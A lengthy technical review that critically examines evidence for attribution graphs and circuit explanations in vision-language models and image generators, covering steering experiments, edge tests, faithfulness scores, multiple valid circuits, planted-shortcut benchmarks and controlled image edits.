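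Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, came closer to testing edges. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model needs to anticipate "accountant". In the graph for Qwen-3 14B, "accountant" features promoted "an" partly through intermediate features. Removing features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening these features helped a great deal, while strengthening random ones didn't help. The effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, which is good evidence that much of the influence passed through intermediate features.

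Tests like these support only the paths that researchers try, but a diagram looks equally certain throughout, even if most of its edges are untested. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* usually changed whole groups of features and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The researchers often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

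If graphs are for generating hypotheses, they should also be better at it than methods that need less computation. Mazur and colleagues tested this on FLUX's tendency to generate some objects in red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as a white stop sign. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three. Features from the graph produced the requested colour in 82% of images, compared with 77% for features that tended to be active alongside the red one, a difference that could be chance. However, features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images compared with 22%. On the other two image generators, among images that had shown the wrong colour, features from the graph had a clearer lead in producing the requested one, at 82% against 63% on one generator and 66% against 41% on the other. The idea for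 this experiment came from an open-ended search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so it is unclear how often a graph leads to a hypothesis this useful.

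## How well have traced graphs of vision-language models been tested?

Most tests of attribution graphs have involved language models or image generators. Only a few studies have traced the internal computation of VLMs that answer questions about images. To check their results, researchers have changed groups of features, patches of the image or whole sets of components, but rarely a single edge.

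### Turning Mars into Earth

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces Gemma-3-4B's responses to a small number of images, including a planet, a sea otter, a hand and a sum. In the paper's best-known test, the researchers gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, then with a picture of Earth, and traced a graph for each. They then went back to the Mars picture, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and switched on the visual features for Earth from the other graph. The later features and the output changed to Earth-related concepts.

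Changing a feature's activity in this way is called steering. To move a feature from activity z to a new value v, the researchers add

(v − z) × d

to the network's internal signals, where d is the pattern that the feature normally contributes.

The paper says that these experiments prove the circuits "causal and controllable". The swap is good evidence that the chosen features can control the output, but weaker evidence about how the model originally arrived at "Mars", because the researchers suppressed one set of features and activated another at the same time. If strong Earth features make the model output "Earth" whatever the picture shows, the swap would have worked even if the Mars features had played no part. Suppressing the Mars features alone would test whether they contributed. Activating the same number of random features would show how much of the change comes merely from disturbing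 the network.

The swap also provides little evidence about individual edges. The later features changed in the direction the graph predicted, which somewhat supports the overall path, but many different sets of edges could lead from Earth features to the word "Earth".

The researchers also ran all their interventions on the replacement model, not on Gemma itself. If the transcoders miss a route that Gemma uses, that route will be absent from both the graph and the test. They judged the results by inspecting how the predictions changed, and they acknowledge that quantitative evaluation is difficult because circuits take so much human effort to build. Tracing one graph took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and working out what its thousand or so features responded to took about 20 hours. So "causal" seems fair for some groups of features in the replacement model, but it is too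 strong for Gemma's own computation or for the edges in the diagrams.

### Naming features that respond to images

Researchers can interpret a text feature by reading the words that activate it. Image features are harder to interpret because Gemma's vision encoder mixes information from across the picture before passing 256 image tokens to the language part. For each token, the researchers used attention rollout to map which regions the encoder had drawn on. They then looked at these maps for the images that most activated a feature.

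Each map belongs to a token, so all features active on that token share the same map, even if one responds to the shape of a hand and another to the colour of skin. The researchers also found that the maps were noisy and that some failed to highlight the relevant region at all.

To make features easier to name, the researchers examined them on 20 to 100 extra images related to the one they were tracing. For the sea otter image, 30 more pictures of sea otters made them more certain of what a feature represented. But a feature that is active on all 30 might respond to wet fur or to water. Pictures of wet dogs and dry otters would better test whether it responds to otters.

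The graph for Mars included features that the researchers associated with rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. They compare this to how a planet makes people think of spacecraft. The features may instead respond to something the pictures have in common, such as a bright object against a black sky. Interpretations like these affect the edges too, because the researchers grouped features by hand according to what the features seemed to do, then added up the edges between the groups.

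### Two accounts of a missing finger

Gemma gave five as the number of fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand, and the paper explains this mistake in two ways. According to the main text, strong "hand" features activated "five" and overshadowed the features that can count objects in a picture. In the appendix, the researchers report finding no feature for six, or for six objects, in the graph. The score for "6" was also no higher than for unrelated digits such as 1 or 7. They therefore lean towards the view that the vision encoder never properly passed on the number of fingers.

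In the first account, the count reaches the language part of the model but other features suppress it, while in the second it never gets there. The graph doesn't show which account is right because it omits inactive features, whether they were suppressed or never received any input.

Researchers could also train a probe to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands using only the image tokens. If the probe failed, that would favour the second account. Another test would be to suppress the feature that links hands to "five" and see whether Gemma then answered "six" or some other number. On both accounts, a visual feature for hands led to "five", and the graph supports this narrower claim best.

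### Deleting patches and measuring a graph's shape

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders for the same model. To find the patches behind a descriptive word in a caption, they gave each patch the score

score = Σ aᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where aᵢ and dᵢ are again a feature's activity and output pattern, and g measures how the word's score responds to small changes in the layer's output. They then blanked out the ten patches with the highest scores. In their examples, the word's probability fell further than it did for ten patches chosen with sparse autoencoders.

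This tests regions. The formula adds up the features' separate contributions without using the edges between them, so the result would be the same if every edge in the traced graph were wrong. The paper also presents the comparison through individual examples, which makes it hard to judge how often the advantage holds.

As a check, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Blanking out the ten top-ranked patches had almost no effect on the answer. That is reassuring about Gemma, but it provides little evidence about the ranking, because deleting any ten patches will have no effect if the model ignores the picture. The graphs are more informative because they showed very few connections between the image and the answer. A method that always drew such connections would have failed this check.

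The same researchers also asked whether a graph's overall shape could reveal a hallucination. They used 150 of Gemma's responses to HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had labelled 50 of them as correct and 100 as hallucinated.

| Average for each graph | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers spanned by a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
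| Distance between a path's first and last tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Spread of activity across features (entropy) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of activity from the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The differences in the last three rows were statistically significant. A simple classifier that used all five measures had an AUC of 0.68, which means it would give a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. A classifier that guessed scored 0.55 instead of the 0.50 expected in the long run, which gives an idea of how much luck matters with only 150 responses.

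The last two measures depend on how active the features are, and researchers could calculate them without drawing any edges. Of the three that describe paths, only the distance between tokens differed significantly. That difference may partly reflect length, since the ends of a path can be further apart in a longer question or answer. A classifier that used only the lengths would be a useful comparison. At best, the result shows that graphs of wrong answers look slightly different on average, not that any particular path caused an error.

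The features were also hard to name. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active on just one distinct token, and about half were active on 21 to 100. Requiring a single token is a strict standard, because a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy" and "terrier". But 45 features were active on all 2,413 tokens in the sample, and a reader could probably learn little from a node for one of them. Damianos and colleagues recommend treating their traces as "diagnostic approximations".

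### Circuits in the original models

Researchers can avoid the problems of a replacement model by studying the parts of the original network. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that are enough to perform a task. The components were attention heads and single neurons, each at a particular position in the input. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, including counting objects and arithmetic. Each task had an image version and a text version, so a model might count the bananas in a picture or in a list of words.

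They paired each prompt with another that had a different answer, and estimated how much the model's preference would shift if one component took its activity from the second prompt. They ranked the components by this estimate and kept the highest. On prompts they hadn't used for the ranking, they then replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit and calculated

faithfulness = (C − N) / (F − N)

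F, C and N are each the right answer's score minus the score of the other prompt's answer. F is measured in the full model, C when only the circuit keeps its original activity, and N when no component does. If F is 4, N is −4 and C is 2.4, faithfulness is (C − N) / (F − N) = 6.4 / 8 = 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. These circuits contained an average of 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images.

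The 0.8 cut-off allows up to a fifth of the effect to come from outside the circuit, which is normal for the field. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

The image and text circuits for the same task overlapped by only about 18%, where 0% is the overlap expected by chance. The overlap was close to zero for components that processed the picture or the list, 12% for those that processed the question, and 38% for those at the final token, where the answer appears.

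Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. For example, when a model answered a text question, they kept the question-processing components from its image circuit instead of those from its text circuit. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the components that processed the question or those at the final token, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped those that processed the picture or list. They conclude that the two circuits process the question and produce the answer in equivalent ways, but process the data differently.

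The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain. The few components that the circuits share may account for most of the circuits' effect, in which case the swap would succeed even if the other components contributed nothing. Repeating the swap with only the components that differ would test this.

The researchers also used their findings to improve the models. They had noticed that the internal states of image tokens come to resemble those of matching text only in later layers, so they copied the late states back into earlier layers and ran the model again. With the best layers they found, accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 17.8 points for Pixtral on sentiment to 0.3 for Qwen on factual recall. Doing the same with text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases,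 so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also worked on original models. They asked five VLMs about objects that weren't in the picture, added noise to the image tokens, and restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time to see how much it helped the right answer. They grouped blocks that helped more when the model had answered correctly into a "grounding pathway", and blocks that helped more when it had hallucinated into a "hallucination pathway". Weakening the hallucination pathway reduced hallucinations by up to 76%, while accuracy fell by no more than 2 points.

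This is strong evidence that some of these blocks matter. But calling a set of blocks a "pathway" suggests that one block influences the next, which the researchers didn't test. They also report that the blocks are highly redundant, because the effect of restoring them all together was on average only 32% of the sum of the sizes of their separate effects. Some of that gap may come from blocks that work against each other. If one block raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 1, restoring both raises it by 2, which is half of 3 + 1 even though neither block is redundant.

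### What an edge test requires

None of these experiments tests an edge on its own. Removing a feature, like removing a hub neuron, tests the node and not the edges drawn from it. The same is true of the feature removals that Mazur and colleagues used to check their graphs of image generators.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that path patching deals with this problem by changing what travels along one path and leaving the rest of the network alone. Suppose a graph explains how a model counts the red squares to the left of a blue circle, and has an edge from a "blue circle" feature to a "left of" feature. Removing "blue circle" cuts the right answer's lead from 3 to 1. The model may have used the circle to work out what was on its left, or only to check that there was a circle.

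To find out, a researcher removes "blue circle" and records how active "left of" becomes. In a second run, they keep "blue circle" but set "left of" to the recorded value, which leaves the circle's other effects intact. If the lead falls to 1 again, the circle's influence on "left of" can account for its whole effect. If the lead stays at 3, the circle mattered in some other way, and the edge is a poor explanation of the answer.

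The first run also captures indirect influence, where "blue circle" changes another feature that then changes "left of". To test only the direct edge, the researcher has to hold the features in between fixed. The researcher also has to decide whether to hold attention fixed. Doing so matches how researchers calculate an attribution graph's edges, while letting attention change also shows whether "blue circle" affects where the model attends. The researcher then has to compare the result with random edges between similar layers that change their targets by a similar amount, because any large enough disturbance may change the answer.

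Testing every edge this way takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients and test only the most promising edges. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers had developed and evaluated these edge-based methods only on language models. It extends them to models that process only images.

Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, came closest to an edge test in a VLM. Qwen3-VL-4B had to give the coordinates of a box around an object while a patch covered 40% of the object's box. The model's last internal state is a list of 2,560 numbers. Juanico picked out the half that contributed most to the coordinates, then estimated which edges carried the patch's effects to that half. For comparison, Juanico repeated this estimate for the other half and for a random half. The table shows, in percentage points, how removing the highest-ranked edges changed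 the share of objects the model located correctly in 300 new pictures.

| Edges removed | Ranked for the coordinate half | Ranked for the other half | Ranked for a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.2 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| 25 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| 50 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.9 |
| 100 | −3.4 | −2.9 | −3.2 |
| 200 | −9.7 | −19.2 | −16.6 |

Juanico concludes that the edges ranked for the coordinates are precise but incomplete, meaning that the strongest ones matter but the model also needs many others to find the object. The evidence that they are incomplete is much stronger. Removing 200 of them did about half as much damage as removing 200 of the edges ranked for the other half. The evidence that they are precise comes mainly from the test with 100 edges, where removing them did more damage, but only by one or two pictures out of 300.

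The experiment doesn't include randomly chosen edges, since all three columns contain the top edges from some ranking. It also removes edges in large groups, so it can't confirm any single edge. But it shows that edges chosen because they seem to produce the written answer can miss much of what the model needs to find the object.

Results from language models are mixed. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) changed source features in graphs of 300 conversations and measured the effect on the target features they pointed to. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, the target almost always changed in the predicted direction. This is encouraging, but the test did not cover weaker edges, and a target feature can change without affecting the answer.

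*Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a language model's graphs before and after researchers edited a fact the model had learned. It ranked the nodes in six ways and tested the top nodes from each ranking. The only ranking based purely on edges did about as well as a random selection. The study covered just eight edits, so this result may not hold more widely, but it is a reason not to assume that edges add useful information to a list of nodes.

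### Different circuits that pass the same test

More than one circuit can pass the same test of sufficiency. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The table shows what happens when the input is 1. Each circuit keeps only the parts in its name and sets the others to 0.

| Test | Full network | Only A | Only B | A and B |
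|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's output in the first row. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because "only A" and "only B" are the same size and each leaves out half of what the network does. Only the circuit with both parts matches the full network in all three rows.

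This also happens in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) checked every possible circuit in some very small networks and found several that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. It also found that a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of the problem for language models, in which two circuits both perform almost as well as the full model but share few edges. For example, if each circuit has 100 edges and they share 20, they have only 11% of their 180 distinct edges in common, and their diagrams would look almost unrelated.

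A circuit for one input may also fail on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found separate circuits for individual sentences in a grammar task. When the researchers used one sentence's circuit on a second sentence, the score fell from 0.12 to −0.22, and a negative score means the circuit pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The second sentence's circuit worked much better on the first sentence, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.34 for the first sentence's own circuit.

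One reply is that different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input's statistical properties while keeping the task the same, and found structurally different circuits that carried out the same computation. If so, two diagrams could show different components and still both show the correct steps. Nikankin and colleagues' successful swaps also suggest that different circuits can do the same computation.

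*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this reply on its own circuits, which varied with reasonable choices in the analysis, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because they studied different sources of variation. Together they suggest that researchers can't assume two circuits are equivalent and need to swap them to find out.

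Researchers may also find several circuits because the model uses several, not because the test is flawed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes earlier work in which a language model used several parallel routes to write the same answer. A diagram of one route would then be true but incomplete. A more serious possibility is that the model doesn't normally use the circuit, which works only because the researchers switched off everything else. A sufficiency test gives the same result in both cases.

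*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured how common alternatives are in language models from three families by testing every subset of the small groups of neurons that a study would typically report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Removing neurons by setting them to zero also led to completely different conclusions than giving the same neurons activity from another input. Juanico set edges to zero, while Nikankin and colleagues used activity from another prompt, so each might have got different results with the other's method.

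If the pattern with confidence also holds for VLMs, a single traced graph will be least reliable for answers the model is unsure of, which are often the ones people most want explained.

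## Can edited inputs and planted shortcuts expose a false explanation?

When several circuits can pass the same test, it helps to know beforehand how the model reasons. Researchers can approximate this by changing one fact in an image or question so that rival explanations of the model predict different answers. They can also train a model to reason in a particular way, then check whether an explanation method detects it.

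### Edits that separate rival accounts

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a well-chosen change can reveal. The researchers gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. In their example, the answer for the first picture is red, the colour of the leftmost square. The second picture has different colours, and the answer to its question is black, the colour of the rightmost square. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the final token from the second run into the first.

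If that state held a position, the model should answer "blue", the colour of the rightmost square in the first picture, and if it held a colour, the model should answer "black". Copying the state at any layer up to 19 left the answer at "red", copying it at layers 20 to 22 gave "blue", and copying it at later layers gave "black". The model therefore identified the relevant position before it retrieved the colour.

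Edits to the input follow the same logic and don't require access to the network. They can show that a relation barely affects a model's output. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changed the spatial relation in captions and compared CLIP's matching scores for the true and false versions. CLIP scored the false caption higher 66% of the time. An edge labelled "left of" would be a doubtful explanation of those scores, even if it described the picture accurately.

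A result for one relation may not hold for another. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites earlier work that compared the answers of 14 VLMs with and without a real image. All the capable models used the image to judge left and right, but for vertical relations they relied largely on prior expectations. A graph that explains an answer with "lamp above table" therefore needs more checking than one that uses "lamp left of vase".

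Researchers can also keep the image and edit the question. *RECAP* (2026), a method for detecting false claims about spatial relations, checks a model's answer by asking about relations that contradict or support it. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the cup right of the plate?" can't have based both answers on where the objects are. The method leaves out ambiguous pairs such as "left of" and "in front of", since both can be true at once.

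A bias towards answering "yes" is common enough to matter. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs on spatial questions about photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 88% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 67% of those whose answer was "no". A graph for one of its "yes" answers could show the correct relation even if the model would have said "yes" regardless of that relation.

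### Chest X-rays with a tested region

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used edits to find cases where they knew one region the model needed. For each abnormality that experts had boxed on an X-ray, they asked six VLMs whether there was evidence of it. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when the image editor RadEdit removed the abnormality from the box, and gave the same answer when RadEdit changed everything outside the box.

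When the models answered without written reasoning, only 1,880 of about 37,000 combinations of model and question passed, or 5%. On the ImaGenome dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% passed all the checks. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, answered 58% correctly, and 20% passed. Every question was about an abnormality that was present, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been correct on every question but passed none. Some of the other failures may have occurred because the editor left traces of the abnormality behind.

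Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 explanation methods on the cases that passed. They measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by a highlighted region and the reference box, divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
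| Occlusion (covers one square at a time) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| GradCAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored best among the existing methods on ImaGenome, but it did so by highlighting far too much. It covered almost all of every reference box, and on average 61% of the area it highlighted lay outside the box. The rule for turning heatmaps into boxes also lowered some methods' scores. When the researchers tuned this rule for three of them, the best average rose to 26%, still well below MedFocus's 38%.

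MedFocus is the method that Xiong and colleagues propose. It locates 11 parts of the anatomy, such as the heart and each lung, blacks out one part or a matching pair at a time, and computes

Δ = Σ max(0, log p(token, original image) − log p(token, part blacked out))

where the sum runs over the tokens of the model's original output. If the output is just "yes" and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. MedFocus reports the part or pair with the largest Δ. If nothing lowers the probability of the output by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image.

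The results are good evidence that MedFocus finds the right general area more often than the other methods do. Part of its lead may arise because the benchmark and MedFocus both identify regions by whether removing them changes the output. MedFocus's explanations are also coarse. On ImaGenome, they included the left lung in 75% of cases, and in examples with a small nodule they marked far more of the lung than the nodule itself. Blacking out the selected part reduced the answer's average probability to 0.22, while blacking out an equally large area elsewhere, as a control, reduced it to 0.57. Some of that gap is built into the method, because MedFocus chooses the part with the largest effect.

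Each reference box contains something the model needed, but the model may also have used evidence elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may exclude cases that depend on the whole picture, such as judging whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. This comparison is a relation, so the checks may remove the kind of evidence that an edge is supposed to represent.

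### Two models with known habits

GridVQA-X, the source of the earlier red-square example, goes further by controlling how the models behave. Belsare and colleagues made its pictures as grids of coloured shapes, some sparse and some crowded. Each question names a target and, in most cases, up to three other objects, called anchors, that show where to look. Some questions ask for a count, some ask whether a target exists, and some compare two counts. Some identify objects only by colour or only by shape, and some involve no relation between objects.

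For the question "How many yellow circles are left of the pentagon and above the square?", the generator for the spatial model's dataset adds a yellow circle that is left of the pentagon but not above the square, and another that is above the square but not left of the pentagon. A model that ignores either relation counts too many. On crowded two-anchor counting questions, ignoring one relation gave the right answer only 16% to 17% of the time. In the other dataset, every yellow circle is in the correct area, so counting them all always gives the right answer.

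The researchers trained one copy of MDETR, a model that finds the objects named in a text, on each dataset. The spatial model was at least 98% accurate in every category of its own dataset. The attribute model was perfect on its own dataset but scored 49% on the spatial model's. The table shows how accurately both models and a much larger VLM answered counting questions from the spatial model's dataset in which both colour and shape matter. The first number in each cell is for sparse grids and the second for crowded ones.

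| Relations in the question | Spatial model | Attribute model | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 70% / 36% |
| One | 100% / 100% | 36% / 6% | 20% / 14% |
| Two | 100% / 100% | 8% / 2% | 28% / 10% |
| Three | 100% / 100% | 14% / 0% | 34% / 10% |

Belsare and colleagues tested three methods that highlight parts of the image. DIME separates the effects of the image and the text from those of their interaction, MultiSHAP uses the Shapley interaction index, and the version of MultiViz they tested uses gradients. They scored each method by IoU and by relevance mass accuracy, the share of an explanation's weight that falls on the targets and anchors. The next table gives plain averages over all 38 combinations of question category and grid density, with each model tested on its own dataset.

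| Method | Relevance mass, spatial model | Relevance mass, attribute model | IoU, spatial model | IoU, attribute model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The paper concludes that widely used methods can't distinguish the two models. It says MultiViz doesn't detect the difference because its relevance mass is nearly the same for both. It also says that MultiSHAP gives the attribute model a higher overall figure (0.69) than the spatial model (0.62).

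The relevance scores don't support this conclusion as well as they seem to. A perfect explanation would score 1 for both models, by putting all its weight on the targets and anchors for the spatial model and on the targets alone for the attribute model. Since a perfect method would also produce similar scores, the similarity doesn't show that the methods confuse the models. The low scores do show that the methods put a lot of weight in the wrong places.

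Pictures with matching shapes on the wrong side of the anchor provide a better test, because the attribute model counts those shapes and the spatial model doesn't. When MultiSHAP explained the spatial model, it still highlighted those shapes. DIME's heatmaps for the attribute model were so spread out that they overlapped the correct targets by accident, which made the model look as if it had used the relation.

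MultiSHAP's mistake may still reflect something true about the spatial model. The method hides random parts of the input, sometimes including the pentagon. The question then has no right answer, and the model may fall back on counting every yellow circle, so that circles on the wrong side do affect the output. MultiSHAP could therefore be accurate about how the model behaves on damaged pictures but misleading about how it behaves on the intact one.

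The researchers also tested EMAP and InterSHAP, two methods that each give a single score for how much a model combines the image and the text. They expected the spatial model's score to rise with the number of anchors. On the counting questions in which colour and shape both matter, it fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for EMAP and from 0.92 to 0.63 for InterSHAP as the number of anchors went from one to three. EMAP also attributed about 60% of the attribute model's predictive power to interactions, which the paper calls a hallucination.

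But the attribute model does have to combine its inputs, because it needs the question to know that it should count yellow circles and the picture to count them. As with the synergy scores discussed earlier, we can't tell from these numbers whether the model used "left of" when it combined them. It also isn't obvious that the numbers should rise with more anchors. In sparse grids with three anchors, the answer to 37% of the counting questions was "1", so a model could guess fairly well without looking at the grid.

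Like those in Ky and colleagues' benchmark, the scores in the table don't measure edges. Checking whether MultiSHAP gave the word "left" strong edges for the spatial model and weak ones for the attribute model would test more directly whether a graph reveals the shortcut.

### Does a high score prove the intended reasoning?

The spatial model's accuracy rules out guessing the most common answer, counting every matching shape, counting the most common kind of shape, and ignoring one of the relations, because each of these strategies would often fail on its dataset. But the same generator made the training and test pictures, so a model could score just as well by learning a regularity that nobody thought to remove.

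Even if the model follows the intended rule, it could either compare each yellow circle with the pentagon or find the area left of the pentagon and count the yellow circles there. Both procedures give the same answer for every picture. Researchers can therefore tell from the training whether "left of" belongs in the graph, but not which internal features should connect the picture to the answer.

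The evidence about the attribute model is also somewhat indirect. Its accuracy falls sharply when matching shapes appear in the wrong places, as expected if it counts every matching shape regardless of position. A stronger test would check whether its wrong answers equal the total number of matching shapes.

Some researchers plant the internal steps as well. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers trained to contain a known circuit. A tool called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a network, and the researchers then train a second network to carry out the same steps with weights more like those of an ordinary model. They can score a method for finding circuits by how much of the planted circuit it recovers, including the edges. These networks process sequences of symbols, so the scores provide little evidence about how well a method works on models that process images. *Can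 Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that there is no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit in a real-world transformer.

We don't know how well small models with planted shortcuts represent large ones. Large VLMs certainly have shortcuts that nobody planted. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from GPT-4o's mistakes on real questions, and the best of 15 VLMs answered only 37% of the resulting questions correctly. The low score partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions.

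A large model, by contrast, is unlikely to depend on one shortcut all the time. Like the attribute model, Qwen3-VL-30B does much worse on the counting questions in the table when they include a relation. But it also makes many mistakes when there is no relation, so it may be ignoring relations, miscounting or both. The behavior of the two simple models is unusually clear-cut, so a method that fails on them has a real problem. Even if it passes, it could still fail on a model that mixes several strategies.

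### Reversing a relation

Researchers can apply both tests to a graph. Suppose a VLM says that a cup is to the left of a plate, and the explanation contains the edge "cup, left of, plate". A researcher swaps the two objects, asks the same question, and generates a new graph with the same method. If the edge accurately explains the answer, the edge and the answer should change together.

| In the new graph | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
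|---|---|---|
| The edge reverses | The graph fits the model's behaviour | The graph follows the picture, not the model |
| The edge stays as it was | The graph misses a change that mattered | The graph shows a relation that the answer didn't depend on |
| Neither graph has the edge | The graph leaves out something that mattered | The graph fits the model's behaviour |

Deleting a relation works the same way. A picture of a woman holding an umbrella could be edited so that the umbrella leans on a wall beside her. Both objects are still there, so only the "holding" edge should disappear from the graph. If the model was asked whether she is holding anything, its answer should change too.

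No published study appears to have scored the edges of a graph explanation this way, although researchers have done most of the necessary steps separately. Salazar and colleagues mirrored photographs to reverse left and right, then used the pairs to find which tokens carried the relation inside the model. They tested routes through the network, not the edges of a graph drawn to explain an answer. Sousa and colleagues used a language model as a judge to compare VLMs' written reasoning with the scene graph of each picture. Four of the nine VLMs were at least 79% accurate but had "shortcut rates" above 39%. A shortcut here is a correct answer with reasoning that the judge marked as unfaithful. The comparison shows whether the reasoning fits the picture, but it doesn't test whether the answer depended on that reasoning.

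A graph could also pass the reversal test without revealing anything about the model. Suppose a program detects objects and draws the relations between them without access to the VLM. When two objects swap places, the program reverses the edge between them. If the VLM answers nearly every question correctly, its answers change with the swap too, so the program's graphs would get a nearly perfect score.

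The test is informative only if some answers don't depend on the relation. Suppose the answer changes in 60 of 100 pairs. Software that works from the picture alone draws and reverses the edge in all 100, so its graphs fit the answers in 60. An explanation method that gets 54 of those 60 right, and correctly leaves the edge out in 34 of the other 40, produces graphs that fit in 88. Every study of this kind should report the score of graphs drawn from the picture alone.

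Planted models can supply the missing cases. If a yellow circle moves from the left of the pentagon to the right, the spatial model's count should fall by one and the attribute model's should stay the same. A faithful graph would include the spatial relation for the spatial model and omit it for the attribute model, even though both receive the same two pictures. Graphs drawn from the picture alone would be identical for both models, so they would be wrong for one of them.

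For traced graphs, the names people give to features could bias the result. Someone who has seen the cup on the left may name a feature "left of" when it only responds to cups. The people naming the features should not know which picture a graph came from, and they should use the same names for both graphs.

### When an edit changes too much

It is hard to reverse one relation in a picture without changing anything else. Suppose a cup, a fork and a plate lie in that order from left to right. Swapping the cup and the plate reverses the relation between them, but it also puts the cup to the right of the fork and the plate to its left. If the order is cup, plate, fork, the same swap reverses only one left–right relation. Mirroring the picture reverses all of them, along with any writing. Even a swap that reverses only one relation moves both objects within the frame, so researchers also need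 the earlier control of shifting both objects together.

Edits are much easier to control in computer-made scenes. *VICO* (2026), a system that makes training images for VLMs, edits the scene graph behind a picture and redraws the picture. It then computes the new answer by running the question as a small program on the edited graph, so the answer is certain to match that graph. A researcher could also compare the original and edited graphs to list every relation that changed.

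An edit that moves an object in a photograph must also move its effects on its surroundings. *DOMINO* (2026), an image-editing system, represents a cylinder's shadow on a table as an edge with its own region in the image. When the cylinder moves, both regions have to shift. If an editor moved only the cylinder, a VLM might change its answer because of the leftover shadow. Objects higher in a picture also often look farther away, so raising a cup to test "above" could change the answer to a question about which object is closer.

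A more realistic edit doesn't always give a better explanation. When Xiong and colleagues had MedFocus use RadEdit to paint healthy tissue over each anatomical region instead of blacking it out, the average IoU fell from 38% to 32%. The painted region may still contain some of the evidence, which blacking out removes completely.

Edits inside the network can miss evidence as well. Cui and colleagues trained probes to read an object's place in a row from the image tokens that covered it. They also found this information in background strips that lined up with the objects. Deleting only the cup's tokens after the vision encoder has processed the picture could therefore leave traces of where the cup was. A coloured box drawn tightly around the cup may also leave out some tokens that carry its position.

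A sham edit can show how much the editing process affects the answer and the graph. A researcher could use the same software to remove the cup and put it back in the same place, then ask the question again and redraw the graph. If the answer or the edge changes even though no object has moved, a change after the real swap is weak evidence about the relation.
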